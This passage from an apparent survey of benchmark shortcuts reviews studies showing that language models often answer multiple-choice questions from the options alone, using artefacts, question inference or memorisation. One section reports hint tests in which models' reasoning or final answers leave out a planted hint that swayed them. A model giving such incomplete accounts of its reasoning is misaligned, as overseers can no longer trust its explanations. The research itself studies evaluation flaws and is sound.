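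The test covers only one kind of memory. A model that had memorized the right option's text but not its letter would fail all three prompts, because that text appears either beside every letter or nowhere, yet it would do well on a choices-only prompt. Balepur et al. acknowledge that the test would also miss a model trained on the benchmark with its options in a different order. On HellaSwag, whose right endings come from existing texts, memory of the text is the more likely problem. In recall tests of newer models on a Ukrainian exam for judges, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* found no evidence that memory explains the high scores.

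### Judging options singly or together

Balepur and colleagues wanted to separate the use of cues in single options from comparisons between options, so they showed the models one option at a time, without the question, and had them reply "True" or "False". The solved examples in the prompt were split about evenly between correct options and distractors.

Four true-or-false verdicts are not directly comparable with one choice among four, so the verdicts have to be converted into a score. Let $T$ be the set of options the model calls true and $g$ the correct option. Then

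$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1/4 & \text{if } T \text{ is empty} \\ 0 & \text{if } T \text{ is not empty and } g \notin T \\ 1/|T| & \text{if } g \in T \end{cases}$$

The score is the chance of picking the correct option by guessing among those the model labels true. If it labels the correct option and one distractor true, it scores 1/2. If it labels all four options true, or none of them, it scores 1/4, the same as a random guess.

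On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when they judged each option separately than on the choices-only prompt, which showed all the options together. (Falcon is left out because it judged single options very badly, even with the question.) Balepur et al. conclude that models use the relations between options as well as the individual options. On HellaSwag, LLaMA-2 did better with all four endings and no context than with the context and one ending at a time. Mixtral and Phi-2 did better judging each ending separately, which suggests that cues in single endings account for most of their success. They may also have had trouble with four long endings in one prompt.

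The evidence that models compare options is weaker than it looks, because true-or-false verdicts don't show how a model ranks the options. Suppose a model assigns the correct option a 45% chance of being true and each distractor a 20% chance. It calls all four false and scores 1/4, although picking the likeliest option would give the right answer. The likelihood form of the baseline does use this ranking. Random variation in the replies also affects the scores. When Balepur et al. had LLaMA-2 always give its most probable reply, its score on single options rose on all three benchmarks but stayed below the choices-only score.

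Comparing options doesn't always require knowledge either. Chandak and colleagues show a chemistry question from MMLU-Pro that asks for a change in entropy. Nine of its ten options have the unit J/K, and the correct answer, 0, has no unit. A model can find the odd one out without knowing what entropy is, but only if it sees the options together.

Comparing the options with each other can't explain the Gopher results, because the likelihood format shows the model only one option at a time. The rise on HellaSwag and PIQA must come from whatever makes each option more or less probable on its own.

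### Guessing the question

The answer options for one ARC item are a glass bottle, a metal can, a plastic bottle and an apple core. Given only these options, Mixtral wrote the question "Which of the following is most likely to be biodegradable?" and chose the apple core. The original question was which of the four would decay fastest once thrown away.

Balepur and colleagues call this abductive question inference, after reasoning that looks for the best explanation of what one observes. To test it, they had the model write a question to fit the options, then gave it that question with the options to answer. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was about the same as with the plain choices-only prompt, and on HellaSwag three of the four models did better. To check whether the models were ignoring the questions they had written, Balepur et al. replaced each one with an unrelated question from the same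 benchmark, and accuracy was lower in 11 of 12 cases. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since an unrelated question can mislead a model as well as fail to help it.

The two methods also tended to succeed on the same items, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.32 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This could mean that models infer a question even when they aren't asked to. But some overlap would also occur if certain items are easy by any method, for instance because their distractors are poorly written.

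Balepur et al. then read a sample of the questions that LLaMA-2 had written for ARC, 50 from cases where it then chose the correct option and 50 from cases where it didn't. In the successful cases, 43 of the questions had an answer among the options, and 42% of those matched the original question in meaning. None of the matches had the original wording, which counts against simple memorisation. In the unsuccessful cases, no question matched the original in meaning. The table gives the corresponding figures for each of the four models.

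| Model | Correct choice: answerable | Of these, matching the original | Wrong choice: answerable | Of these, matching the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 86% | 42% | 82% | 0% |
| Falcon 40B | 84% | 38% | 84% | 5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 90% | 38% | 78% | 5% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 56% | 18% | 48% | 4% |

Phi-2, by far the smallest of the four models, is also much worse than the others at reconstructing questions. This could be one reason why choices-only scores rise with size: larger models may be better at guessing the question. But four models that also differ in their training are not enough to establish this.

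When LLaMA-2 chose wrongly, it had usually written a sensible question and answered that question correctly. For example, one item asks which of aluminium, copper, plastic and water is least likely to let electricity flow. LLaMA-2 inferred the right topic but wrote the opposite question, asking for the best conductor, and correctly chose copper.

Balepur et al. used a generous standard for a match, counting two questions as equivalent if they tested the same knowledge. One original question was about how logging companies' failure to replant trees might affect people who need boards in the future. LLaMA-2 generated a question about what happens when demand for lumber is high and the supply of trees is low, and Balepur et al. counted this as a match.

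They also tested how well the inferred questions led to the correct option when someone could answer them reliably. An annotator with access to Google answered 100 of the questions LLaMA-2 inferred for ARC. Of these, 28 matched the original question and always led to the correct option, while 15 had no answer among the options and scored zero. The other 57 had an answer among the options but didn't match the original, and the annotator scored 29.3% on them. Balepur et al. take this as a sign that even the wrong questions are often relevant to the correct option, but with only 57 questions, a score that close to the 25% expected by chance could easily be luck. The annotator scored about 45% over all 100 questions, and nearly all of the margin above chance came from the 28 matches.

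Balepur et al. conclude that question inference explains only part of the choices-only accuracy, and that artefacts may account for the rest. A model can also choose the correct answer after inferring the wrong question. In one ARC item, the question is which part of a pond gives small fish shelter, and the options are rocks, water, frogs and soil. Falcon inferred a question about the non-living parts of an ecosystem and chose rocks, the correct answer, although water and soil would have answered the inferred question equally well.

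### A small model trained on the options

For comparison with the prompted models, Balepur and colleagues trained the much smaller T5-Large on the options alone. They used 90% of each benchmark's training examples and kept the rest to check its progress. Because T5 had much less pretraining than the four larger models, they expected it to rely mainly on annotation artefacts, such as words that crowd workers overuse, rather than knowledge of the world. If a larger model beats T5 without seeing the question, it is probably using something it learned in pretraining.

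On HellaSwag, T5 beat LLaMA-2 by nearly 14 points although it has less world knowledge, so much of the difference between right and wrong endings must be learnable from the dataset. This doesn't show that LLaMA-2, which didn't have T5's training, uses the same artefacts.

LLaMA-2 did better than T5 on ARC, but it is less certain that LLaMA-2 did so by drawing on its pretraining. ARC's training set is small, and small models can miss cues for other reasons too. Chandak and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, which has roughly 500 million parameters, on options alone. On HellaSwag and MMLU, it came close to the much newer Qwen3-4B, which scored 39% on MMLU. But on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which have ten options per question, DeBERTa did no better than giving the same letter every time. Qwen3-4B beat chance on both by a wide margin, scoring 34% on SuperGPQA. DeBERTa's errors didn't fall even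 on its training questions, so Chandak et al. suspect that it couldn't link so many options to their letters. If T5 had a similar difficulty with ARC, its failure would show little about what ARC's options contain.

The MMLU result also suggests that exam questions can contain learnable cues. MMLU, like ARC, consists of exam questions written for people, yet a small model with limited knowledge learned to beat chance by a clear margin from the answer options alone.

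### Reasoning before answering

The 2025 study by Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models from six families, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Each answered 1,000 questions from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test covering 285 subjects. The models answered with and without the question, and with and without writing out their reasoning first.

Balepur et al. found that reasoning significantly raised full accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark (27 in the paper's introduction). With the question hidden, reasoning helped in 15. They also varied how much GPT-5 Mini reasoned. Its reasoning became much longer, but its choices-only accuracy rose only slightly, and two other models showed the same pattern. Balepur et al. suggest that models approach choices-only items in much the same way however long they reason. But longer reasoning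 didn't significantly raise full accuracy either, so the result isn't specific to answering without the question.

On the Ukrainian judges' exam, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* likewise concludes that reasoning does not explain what the strongest models get from the options. Reasoning may still help somewhat, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored six points higher at its default reasoning setting than at a low one on the 385 questions with results for both.

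The SuperGPQA results are the most worrying for the benchmark. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Cohere's Command R scored nearly the same whether or not they saw the question. Their accuracy with the question may therefore come largely from the options, and correcting for guessing would put their knowledge close to zero. All three are among their developers' cheaper models. When they reasoned first, the gap between their scores with and without the question widened noticeably. A likely explanation is that a model that has to answer at once can make little use of a hard graduate question, so it relies on the options.

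One of the researchers read 180 written reasoning traces in which models answered ARC items without the question, 60 each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B. The researcher sorted the strategies into five types, and a trace could contain more than one. A second researcher independently labelled 20 traces and agreed with the first 93% of the time.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
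| Recalling a fact | Favours "need energy to survive" because it is true of all living things |
| Eliminating options | Rejects a food chain in which rabbits eat mice |
| Naming a pattern | Notices that −1, +1, −2 and +2 are symmetrical around zero |
| Inferring the question | Sees oil, coal, trees and aluminium, and guesses that the question asks for a renewable resource |
| Using a shallow cue | Picks a car engine because the other three objects belong in a kitchen |

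Shallow cues appeared in some traces, but the other strategies, which Balepur et al. consider less of a problem, were more common. The prompt may have encouraged those other strategies. It stated that the models were given the options of a multiple-choice question without the question, and that they should use any strategy necessary. These instructions could well lead a model to write about what the question might be. The 2024 prompt had no such instructions, and the likelihood form gives no instructions at all.

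Balepur et al. also tested which strategies predict right and wrong answers. In their statistical model of the ARC traces, using a shallow cue was associated with roughly half the odds of a correct answer. They also report that reasoning which doesn't support the chosen answer predicts failure, but the p-value is 0.067, above the paper's threshold of 0.05. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure.

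Even the result for shallow cues is doubtful. With 60 traces per model, the standard error of the estimated difference between two models can't be lower than about 0.37, but the published table gives 0.14, which would require several times as many traces. If the other standard errors are too small by the same factor, the link between shallow cues and wrong answers could be due to chance.

The clearest difference between correct and wrong answers was in how well the models guessed the question. In ARC traces that included a guess, it matched the original 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% when it answered wrongly. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. No guess reproduced the original wording, though Balepur et al. say they cannot rule out that the questions had leaked into the training data. The 83% is about twice LLaMA-2's 42%, which would fit with newer models being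 better at inferring questions. The figures are not strictly comparable, because LLaMA-2 had to infer a question for every item, while this was optional for the newer models.

### Whether the traces show how models answer

The 83% and 9% figures suggest that models succeed because they guess the question, but the causation could also run the other way. A model might choose an option for its style and then make up a question to suit it. If the option happens to be correct, that question is more likely to resemble the original. Matches would then be much more common among correct answers, even if guessing the question had not helped the model choose. The two-step test of 2024 is somewhat less open to this objection because the model had to write the question before naming an answer, but it could still have built the question around an option it already favoured.

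Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues accept that faithfulness is hard to prove, and they reply to the objection with three checks:

- Most models kept the same answer far more often than chance would predict when they were allowed to reason.
- GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked over 90% of the time.
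- The researchers altered the options of 42 ARC items that the models had answered correctly, for example by repeating the correct option or inserting "banana". Every time, the model either changed its answer or mentioned the alteration in its trace.

The first two checks do not rule out reasoning that only justifies a choice after the fact. A model that had already chosen an option would give the same answer with or without reasoning, and its justification would also make the chosen option easy to identify. The third check is more informative because it tests the effect of a change. But a banana among three statements about biology is hard to overlook, and a model that mentions it might still leave out a subtler cue, such as the style of the correct option. Balepur et al. treat the traces only as "soft evidence" of how models could succeed.

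Tests with planted hints give further reason for caution. Researchers add a hint that favours one answer and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an overall acknowledgement rate of 69.7% by one method of classifying the reasoning traces and 82.6% by another. The rate depends even more on whether one checks the reasoning or the final answer. By a rough keyword count, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers.

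*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this way of measuring faithfulness, arguing that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. If so, a trace that leaves out the hint isn't necessarily misleading. A trace can also mention a hint that had no influence, so the mentions of altered options in the third check don't prove that the traces are faithful.

A better test is to change the feature given as the reason in a trace and see whether the answer changes. Balepur et al. did this with an ARC item that asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, and the reason in its trace was that the engine was the only object not found in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the engine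 with a gas stove, which is also correct but does belong in a kitchen. Gemini then chose the glass bottle as the odd one out, which is wrong. This is what we would expect if the original trace was accurate, but it is a single example and involves a shallow cue. A similar test of question inference would keep the correct option and change the others so that the set suggests a different question.

### Whether guessing the question is a shortcut

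Even if the traces are accurate, a model can guess a question only when the options reveal it. Oil, coal, trees and aluminium suggest a question about renewable resources because few other questions would fit them. On this view, an item that a model can solve by reconstructing the question is still faulty, because the question adds almost nothing to the options.

How serious the fault is depends on what the test is for. ARC tests school science, and a model that infers the missing question about renewable resources from the answer options still has to use the fact that trees grow back and oil doesn't. HellaSwag tests whether a model can follow a given situation, and a model that constructs one to fit an ending hasn't done that.

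In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues apply their rule that answering correctly without the question is a shortcut only when the question the model infers doesn't match the original. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered by majority vote, and a model judged whether the questions matched. Once matches were removed, the share of TruthfulQA items that appeared to have shortcuts fell from 83% to 6%, while 31% of HellaSwag items still counted as having shortcuts.

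The contrast fits with T5's success on HellaSwag, but both figures have problems. Balepur et al. found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so the model may have remembered some of the questions it seemed to infer. They found no HellaSwag items online, but its hidden text is a particular scene or set of instructions, which is much harder to reconstruct than a short factual question. Matches are therefore likely to be rarer on HellaSwag however the model chooses its answer.

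## Whether models use the cues when they can see the question

An answer-only score doesn't show whether a model relies on the same cues when it can see the question. A better test is to keep the options the same and change the question or context so that a different option becomes correct. A model that relies on cues in the options will keep its old answer instead of switching to the new correct one.

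### Editing the context

Srikanth and Rudinger ran this test on RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT from Facebook. A copy trained on both sentences of each item in SNLI, the natural language inference dataset, got 91% of the test set right. A copy trained on the hypotheses alone got 70%. They then picked items that the hypothesis-only copy or a simple word-based classifier had got right, and rewrote the premises by hand to change the correct label. In one hypothesis, a little girl rides her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts this because she is walking an ox through a green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is now true.

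RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right. A model that used only the hypothesis would mostly repeat the label from before the edit and score close to zero. A word-based classifier that saw both sentences got 16%. The items were also hard for people. A second researcher labelled them without seeing the intended answers, and the reported agreement works out at roughly 85%.

Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but RoBERTa scored only 42% on items edited from neutral to entailment. The extra details that SNLI's crowd workers used to make hypotheses neutral may still have pointed to the old label. In a second dataset, the model stayed highly confident in the old answer on a small group of items, which Srikanth and Rudinger attribute to artefacts that overrode the context. RoBERTa mostly followed the context, but they tested only one size of model,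 so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger one would do better.

Besides building their artificial code-word dataset, Feng and colleagues searched SNLI for cues that a hypothesis-only baseline would miss. They gave BERT the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the extra noun solved 15% of the items that BERT had missed with the hypothesis alone. In one of these items, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". Children near cameras are usually smiling in the training data, so the right label is contradiction. Feng and colleagues count this as an artefact because a person would learn almost nothing from the noun. It could also count as a sensible default, since people tend to smile for photographs.

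### HellaSwag without its context

Chizhov and colleagues used a cruder method on HellaSwag. They removed the context, or replaced it with the Latin filler text "Lorem ipsum", and checked whether the model's answer changed. Across their tests, about 68% of answers stayed the same without the context. They conclude that the context is not decisive for those questions because of the answer options.

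In their audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged at least one distractor as incoherent or nonsensical in itself in 85.1% of questions (93.3% of those from WikiHow and 67.8% of those from video captions). One such distractor recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Gemini also flagged 8.0% of questions as having more than one correct option and 1.1% as having a better option than the one marked correct.

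The 85.1% figure is not very reliable. Two people who labelled 100 of the questions agreed on this criterion only 40% of the time, while Gemini's labels matched one person's 79% of the time and the other's 47%. The figure also includes any question with at least one bad distractor, and rejecting one of three distractors only raises a guesser's chance from a quarter to a third.

The 68% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. A model that followed every context perfectly, but could pick 62% of the endings correctly without it, would still give the same answer to 62% of the items with and without the context. In the item about the bearded man, the razor is the most sensible ending either way. A model that sees the context might choose it because shaving follows from what came before, because the other endings are clumsy, or because it knows that people don't scrub floors with a washer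 and dryer. An unchanged correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the model used the context, or whether it relied on knowledge or style.

Wrong answers are more informative, because when a model picks the same distractor with and without the context, the context has not changed its choice. The table shows the percentage of each type of answer for two Qwen 2.5 models, using the likelihood method.

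| | 1.5 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the context | 66 | 84 |
| Right without it | 48 | 62 |
| Right both ways | 45 | 60 |
| Right only with the context | 21 | 24 |
| Right only without it | 3 | 2 |
| Same wrong answer both ways | 24 | 12 |
| Different wrong answers | 7 | 3 |

Accuracy is 18 points higher for the larger model than for the smaller one with the context and 14 points higher without it, so most of the gain also appears in the answer-only baseline. But when its choice without the context was wrong, the smaller model kept that choice 46% of the time after seeing the context, compared with about 31% for the larger model. Some of these "wrong" answers may be defensible, because some questions have several correct options. The larger model's extra instruction training may also explain part of the difference.

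Chizhov and colleagues also report accuracy, with the context shown, on the HellaSwag questions where Gemini found grammatical errors or typos in the distractors. This allows a more direct check on whether larger models gain by exploiting those errors. On these questions, accuracy rises from 69% for the smaller Qwen model to 86% for the larger one. On the remaining questions, it rises from about 59% to about 80%, calculated from the overall figures. Both models do better when the distractors contain errors, but the larger model's lead is 17 points on the flawed questions and about 20 on the rest, a difference small enough to come from rounding. Better use of bad grammar therefore doesn't explain the gain from scale on HellaSwag, though distractors in the remaining questions could still be odd in other ways.

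The filler test shows why Elazar and colleagues warned in 2023 against judging a model by its answers to half the usual input. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy was 64.6% without the context but 52.3% with "Lorem ipsum" in its place. Qwen 2.5 32B scored about the same either way.

Chizhov and colleagues also measured how often the ten models they tested in the likelihood form agreed with one another. Without the context, all ten models chose the right ending on 18% of HellaSwag questions, and at least one did on 75%. If the models had been guessing independently, at least one would have been right on about 94%. The models therefore share misleading preferences as well as helpful ones.

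### Twin sentences

The twin sentences of the Winograd format provide a test of this kind. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed giving credit only when a model gets both twins right. Random guessing then scores 25% instead of 50%, and a model that picks the same answer for both twins every time scores zero.

They first applied this to a large RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande. Only 568 of the 1,267 validation sentences still have their twins. The model got 71% of those sentences right, but got both sentences right in 58% of pairs. Its accuracy on the whole validation set was 78%, which implies about 84% on the sentences without a twin. The unpaired sentences are evidently easier, possibly because they contain more cues.

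To check for artefacts, they deleted both candidate names from each sentence, leaving text such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and had the model choose between the names. It got 31% of WinoGrande pairs right, slightly more than chance would usually produce, and 40% of pairs from the older, expert-written Winograd challenge. WinoGrande therefore has fewer such cues than the Winograd challenge, but it may not be entirely free of them.

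Elazar and colleagues then tested models without training them on the task. They replaced the pronoun with the noun it refers to and hid the word that differs between the twin sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ___", the model has to choose "large" over "small". When "the brown suitcase" replaces the second "the trophy", the correct choice is "small".

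Let $s$ be the share of single sentences a model gets right and $p$ the share of pairs. When a model picks the same word for both twins, it gets exactly one of them right. The share of pairs in which this happens is

$$2(s - p)$$

This share is 50% for a model that guesses at random. The table gives $s$, $p$ and the same-word share in percent. ALBERT is a variant of BERT from Google.

| Model | Winograd: single / pairs / same word | WinoGrande: single / pairs / same word |
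|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 57 / 15 / 83 | 53 / 11 / 84 |
| BERT-large | 61 / 24 / 75 | 56 / 13 / 86 |
| RoBERTa-base | 63 / 27 / 72 | 56 / 15 / 83 |
| RoBERTa-large | 74 / 48 / 52 | 55 / 13 / 85 |
| ALBERT-base | 55 / 13 / 85 | 53 / 8 / 90 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 79 / 58 / 42 | 59 / 21 / 76 |
| *Random guessing* | *50 / 25 / 50* | *50 / 25 / 50* |

On the Winograd challenge, the larger version of each model gets far more pairs right. On WinoGrande, every model is below chance on pairs, and only ALBERT improves much with size. The same-word shares don't fit Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that the models perform randomly on WinoGrande. The models nearly always pick the same word whichever name is in the sentence, and in the few pairs where they do switch, they are usually right. RoBERTa-large, for example, got both twins right in about 13% of pairs and both wrong in about 3%. The context does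 shift these models toward the right answer, but usually not enough to overcome a preference for one of the words.

The two tests may conflict because of memorisation as well as cues. The Winograd sentences were widely available online, and Elazar and colleagues found signs that RoBERTa had memorised the trophy example. Larger models generally memorise more, so the rise on the older test is weak evidence of better reasoning.

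The result on WinoGrande depends partly on the format. A model that has to choose between "large" and "small" can favour the more common word. In the Gopher experiment, the scored text after the name was the same for both options, which removes this bias. A RoBERTa model trained on the new format got 65% of pairs right, compared with 56% in the original format, so the new format is not harder in general. But training can teach a model to stop favouring one word.

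Scoring by pairs could not overturn the results of the best recent models. The commercial models that reached 94% or more in 2026 answered only a sample of WinoGrande, but a model that scored 94% on all 1,267 validation sentences would make about 76 errors. Even if every error fell in a different pair, it would still get 208 of the 284 pairs right, or 73%. A model that stuck to its preferred answer regardless of context could not reach that score.

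### HellaSwag questions with a changed context

HellaSwag has no twins, so Li, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that tested Gopher, wrote new versions of its questions in *HellaSwag-Pro*. They took 1,600 questions, half from HellaSwag and half from a Chinese counterpart they built, and made seven variants of each with help from Qwen-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba. Human annotators checked the variants.

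Two of the variants are directly relevant to cues. In "scenario refinement", the four endings stay the same, but the context changes so that a former distractor becomes correct. In "problem restatement", Qwen-Max rewords the context and the correct ending but leaves the distractors unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent on the English questions for the Qwen 2.5 family. The first three columns of results use the likelihood method with the context shown. For the last column, the models were given all the options and three solved examples, and reasoned step by step in English.

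| Parameters | Original | Correct ending reworded | Context changed | Context changed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 50 | 67 | 35 | 32 |
| 1.5 billion | 57 | 75 | 35 | 47 |
| 3 billion | 62 | 78 | 34 | 49 |
| 7 billion | 66 | 82 | 33 | 54 |
| 14 billion | 69 | 83 | 35 | 55 |
| 32 billion | 70 | 83 | 34 | 58 |
| 72 billion | 72 | 86 | 34 | 58 |

Under the likelihood method, rewording the correct endings raised accuracy by 13 to 18 points at every model size, although Li and colleagues had expected it to make those endings harder to find. The rewording probably helped because it added a stylistic cue. The correct ending was now fluent text from a modern model, while the distractors were still clumsy text from the first GPT.

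The Chinese questions serve as a control, because Qwen-Max had written all of their endings, right and wrong. Rewording them hardly changed accuracy. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 71% on the originals and 69% on the reworded versions. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Its accuracy rose from 71% to 85% in English and didn't change in Chinese, so the effect isn't limited to models related to Qwen-Max.

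This is good evidence that models respond to the style of the options even when they can see the context. Part of the English gain may come from the reworded contexts, since Gemini had flagged errors in 31% of HellaSwag's contexts. Whether larger models respond more strongly depends on the measure. The gain falls from about 17 points for the smallest model to 14 for the largest, but the largest had fewer errors to correct. Rewording removed about a third of the smallest model's errors and half of the largest model's.

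The results on the changed contexts are less favorable to larger models. Accuracy on the original contexts rises by over 22 points from the smallest model to the largest, but it stays at 33% to 35% when the context is changed so that a former distractor becomes correct. By this measure, larger models do no better when the correct ending isn't the one HellaSwag's makers took from real text.

However, some of the new correct answers are poor. In the example Li and colleagues print, a woman bends down and grabs a barbell, then changes her mind. "Instead of lifting the barbell, she" is supposed to continue with "swings and lands in her arms", which was a nonsensical distractor in the original question and is still nonsensical. A model that rejects it may still have used the context. People scored 96% on the English variants, but that figure averages all seven types and is based on only 25 original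 questions.

The Chinese version again helps separate the explanations, because its distractors are better written. When the context of the Chinese questions changes, accuracy under the likelihood method rises from 36% for the smallest Qwen model to 44% for the largest, close to the ten-point rise on the original Chinese questions. Larger models therefore follow a changed context better, at least when the new correct answer is reasonable text. On the English questions, clumsy wording probably hides some of that improvement.

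How the question is asked matters even more. With reasoning and solved examples, the largest Qwen model gets 58% of the changed English questions right and the smallest 32%. The solved examples can't fully explain this rise with size, because accuracy also rises from 29% to 51% when the models reason without them. Reasoning may help, and so may seeing all the options together, but the experiment changed both at once.

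A third variant shows how misleading the likelihood method can be. It ends the context with a negation, such as "The lady will not", and makes the least reasonable ending correct. Accuracy under the likelihood method is 5% to 7% at every size, far below the 25% expected by chance. Sentences about what a person will *not* do rarely end with something absurd, so the correct ending is still improbable as text. With reasoning and examples, accuracy rises from 42% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest, so the larger models can evidently handle the negation.

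Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more robust. In English, the drop from original to variant questions grows from 11 points for the smallest Qwen model to 24 for the largest. But a model that scores low on the originals has fewer points to lose, and the share of variants that a model gets right along with the original question rises from 21% to 35% across the same models. These figures come from the likelihood method, which accounts for much of the trouble with the negated and changed contexts.

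### Cues from training and from the prompt

A model can also pick up cues from the solved examples in its prompt. If every positive film review among the examples happened to mention a Tuesday, a model might label the next review that mentions a Tuesday as positive. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, found that models exploit such patterns in classification and extraction tasks, and that larger models are more likely to do so.

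This supports the idea that larger models are better at exploiting cues, but only cues that the prompt supplies. Solved examples are meant to let a model work out the task from a few cases, and a model that is better at this may also be better at learning an accidental pattern in them. The Gopher results with the question hidden were zero-shot, so the prompt had no solved examples from which to learn such a pattern.

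Elazar and colleagues found a similar effect of examples in 2023 with their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test. They replaced the premise of an inference item with an unrelated one from elsewhere in the dataset. If a model had labelled the hypothesis true or false, its answer should then change to neutral. Attentiveness is the percentage of these answers that change. On MNLI, a large inference dataset, the attentiveness of a GPT-3 model fell from 92.9% with no examples to 66.0% with one example of each label and 62.0% with three. Its accuracy on the ordinary questions improved over the same range, even though its answers depended on the premise less often.

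The effect of size in their results depends on how the models were trained. T5 had already been trained on labelled data that includes MNLI. Flan-T5 is T5 trained further on 1,836 tasks with instructions. The table gives attentiveness on MNLI in percent, first without examples or additional training and then after Elazar and colleagues trained the model specifically on MNLI. A dash means they did not report a figure.

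| Model | No additional training | After training on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 76.6 | 81.3 |
| T5-large | 72.9 | 71.5 |
| T5-3B | 70.5 | – |
| Flan-T5-base | 66.5 | 81.8 |
| Flan-T5-large | 94.8 | 77.1 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 98.9 | – |

Without additional training, larger Flan-T5 models are much more attentive to the premise than smaller ones. But after training on MNLI, the large version ignores the premise more often than the base version does. In five of the six model families that Elazar and colleagues trained on MNLI, the large version was less attentive than the base version.

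MNLI's hypotheses contain many artefacts, and a model trained on the hypotheses alone can reach 61.7% accuracy, compared with 35.4% for always giving the most common label. A larger model trained on such data may learn the artefacts more thoroughly. That would also fit the results for the original T5 models, which become slightly less attentive with size even without additional training. The prompts may account for some of the difference between T5 and Flan-T5, because only Flan-T5's prompt included instructions, which Elazar and colleagues found made models more attentive.

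These results help explain why the evidence on size conflicts. Larger models seem more likely to use a cue when they can learn from training data or solved examples that it works. When nothing in the task teaches the cue, larger models can be better at following the context, as Flan-T5 was. The zero-shot tests of Gopher are closer to the second situation, although Gopher could also have learned which phrasings are common from the web text in its training data.

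Even a model that has learned to rely on a cue may not need it. Elazar and colleagues retrained T5-large on MNLI with added items that had mismatched premises and the label "neutral". Its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on the ordinary questions stayed at 89.3%. If the model had been getting many of its correct answers by ignoring the premise, its accuracy should have fallen. But it may only have learned another shortcut, answering "neutral" when the two sentences are about different subjects. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass their test by checking whether the sentences share words. When they instead added mismatched examples to GPT-3's prompt, its attentiveness rose from 66% to 77%, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 66%.

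## Whether the cues can be filtered out

Elazar and colleagues changed the model by retraining T5, but researchers comparing existing models can only change the test. HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA tried to filter out cues in advance by running draft questions through a model and discarding those that were too easy for it. This removes the cues that the filtering model can use, but later models have used others.

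### Filtering distractors and filtering questions

Adversarial filtering, as Zellers and colleagues used it for HellaSwag, changes the distractors and leaves the right endings alone:

1. A language model writes far more wrong endings than the test needs.
2. The researchers split the questions at random into two parts. On the first part, they train a second model, the discriminator, to pick out the real ending.
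3. In the second part, they replace the wrong endings that the discriminator easily rejects with others from the pool.
4. They repeat this with a new split and a fresh discriminator until its accuracy stops falling.

How far the accuracy falls depends on the model that writes the endings as well as the discriminator. A small language model wrote the distractors for SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor. When Zellers and colleagues filtered that model's output with BERT, BERT's accuracy stopped falling at about 75%, because it could recognize almost every ending in the pool as machine-written. With endings written by GPT, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected by chance.

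That result was for video captions, which are short. On WikiHow articles, BERT's accuracy stopped falling at about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three, because longer machine-written endings have more chances to contain a mistake. Zellers and colleagues used two sentences. About two thirds of HellaSwag's validation questions come from WikiHow, so on most of the benchmark BERT could still tell some right endings from wrong ones after filtering.

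The human check then brought cues back. After filtering, BERT got 25.5% of the caption questions right, but people got only 60%, because many of the wrong endings were plausible. Crowd workers marked the realistic wrong endings, and the researchers replaced them. Human accuracy rose to 94%, but BERT's also rose, to over 50%. A better model can often reject endings that people find absurd.

Zellers and colleagues remarked that HellaSwag, which was built to be hard for BERT, seemed to be hard for every other model of 2019 too. One older system fell from 59% on SWAG to 33% on HellaSwag. But BERT was the strongest model they tested, so these results showed only that the filter worked against weaker models. Zellers and colleagues expected to have to repeat the filtering as models improved.

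WinoGrande has no pool of spare distractors, so its filter, AFLite, removes whole questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues used RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers. They then trained 64 simple linear classifiers on those numbers, each on a different random sample of questions, and had each classifier answer the questions outside its sample. A question's score is

$$\text{predictability} = \frac{\text{classifiers that answered it correctly}}{\text{classifiers that attempted it}}$$

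AFLite removed the questions with the highest scores, if those were at least 0.75, and repeated the process on the rest, cutting the set from about 44,000 questions to about 12,000. It takes little compute because RoBERTa processes each question only once, but it can only detect patterns that a linear classifier can find in RoBERTa's embeddings.

PIQA went through a similar filter based on BERT, but Gopher still scored 73% on it with the question hidden, compared with 51% on WinoGrande. The twin sentences therefore probably explain WinoGrande's flat baseline better than the filter does.

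### An exam for judges

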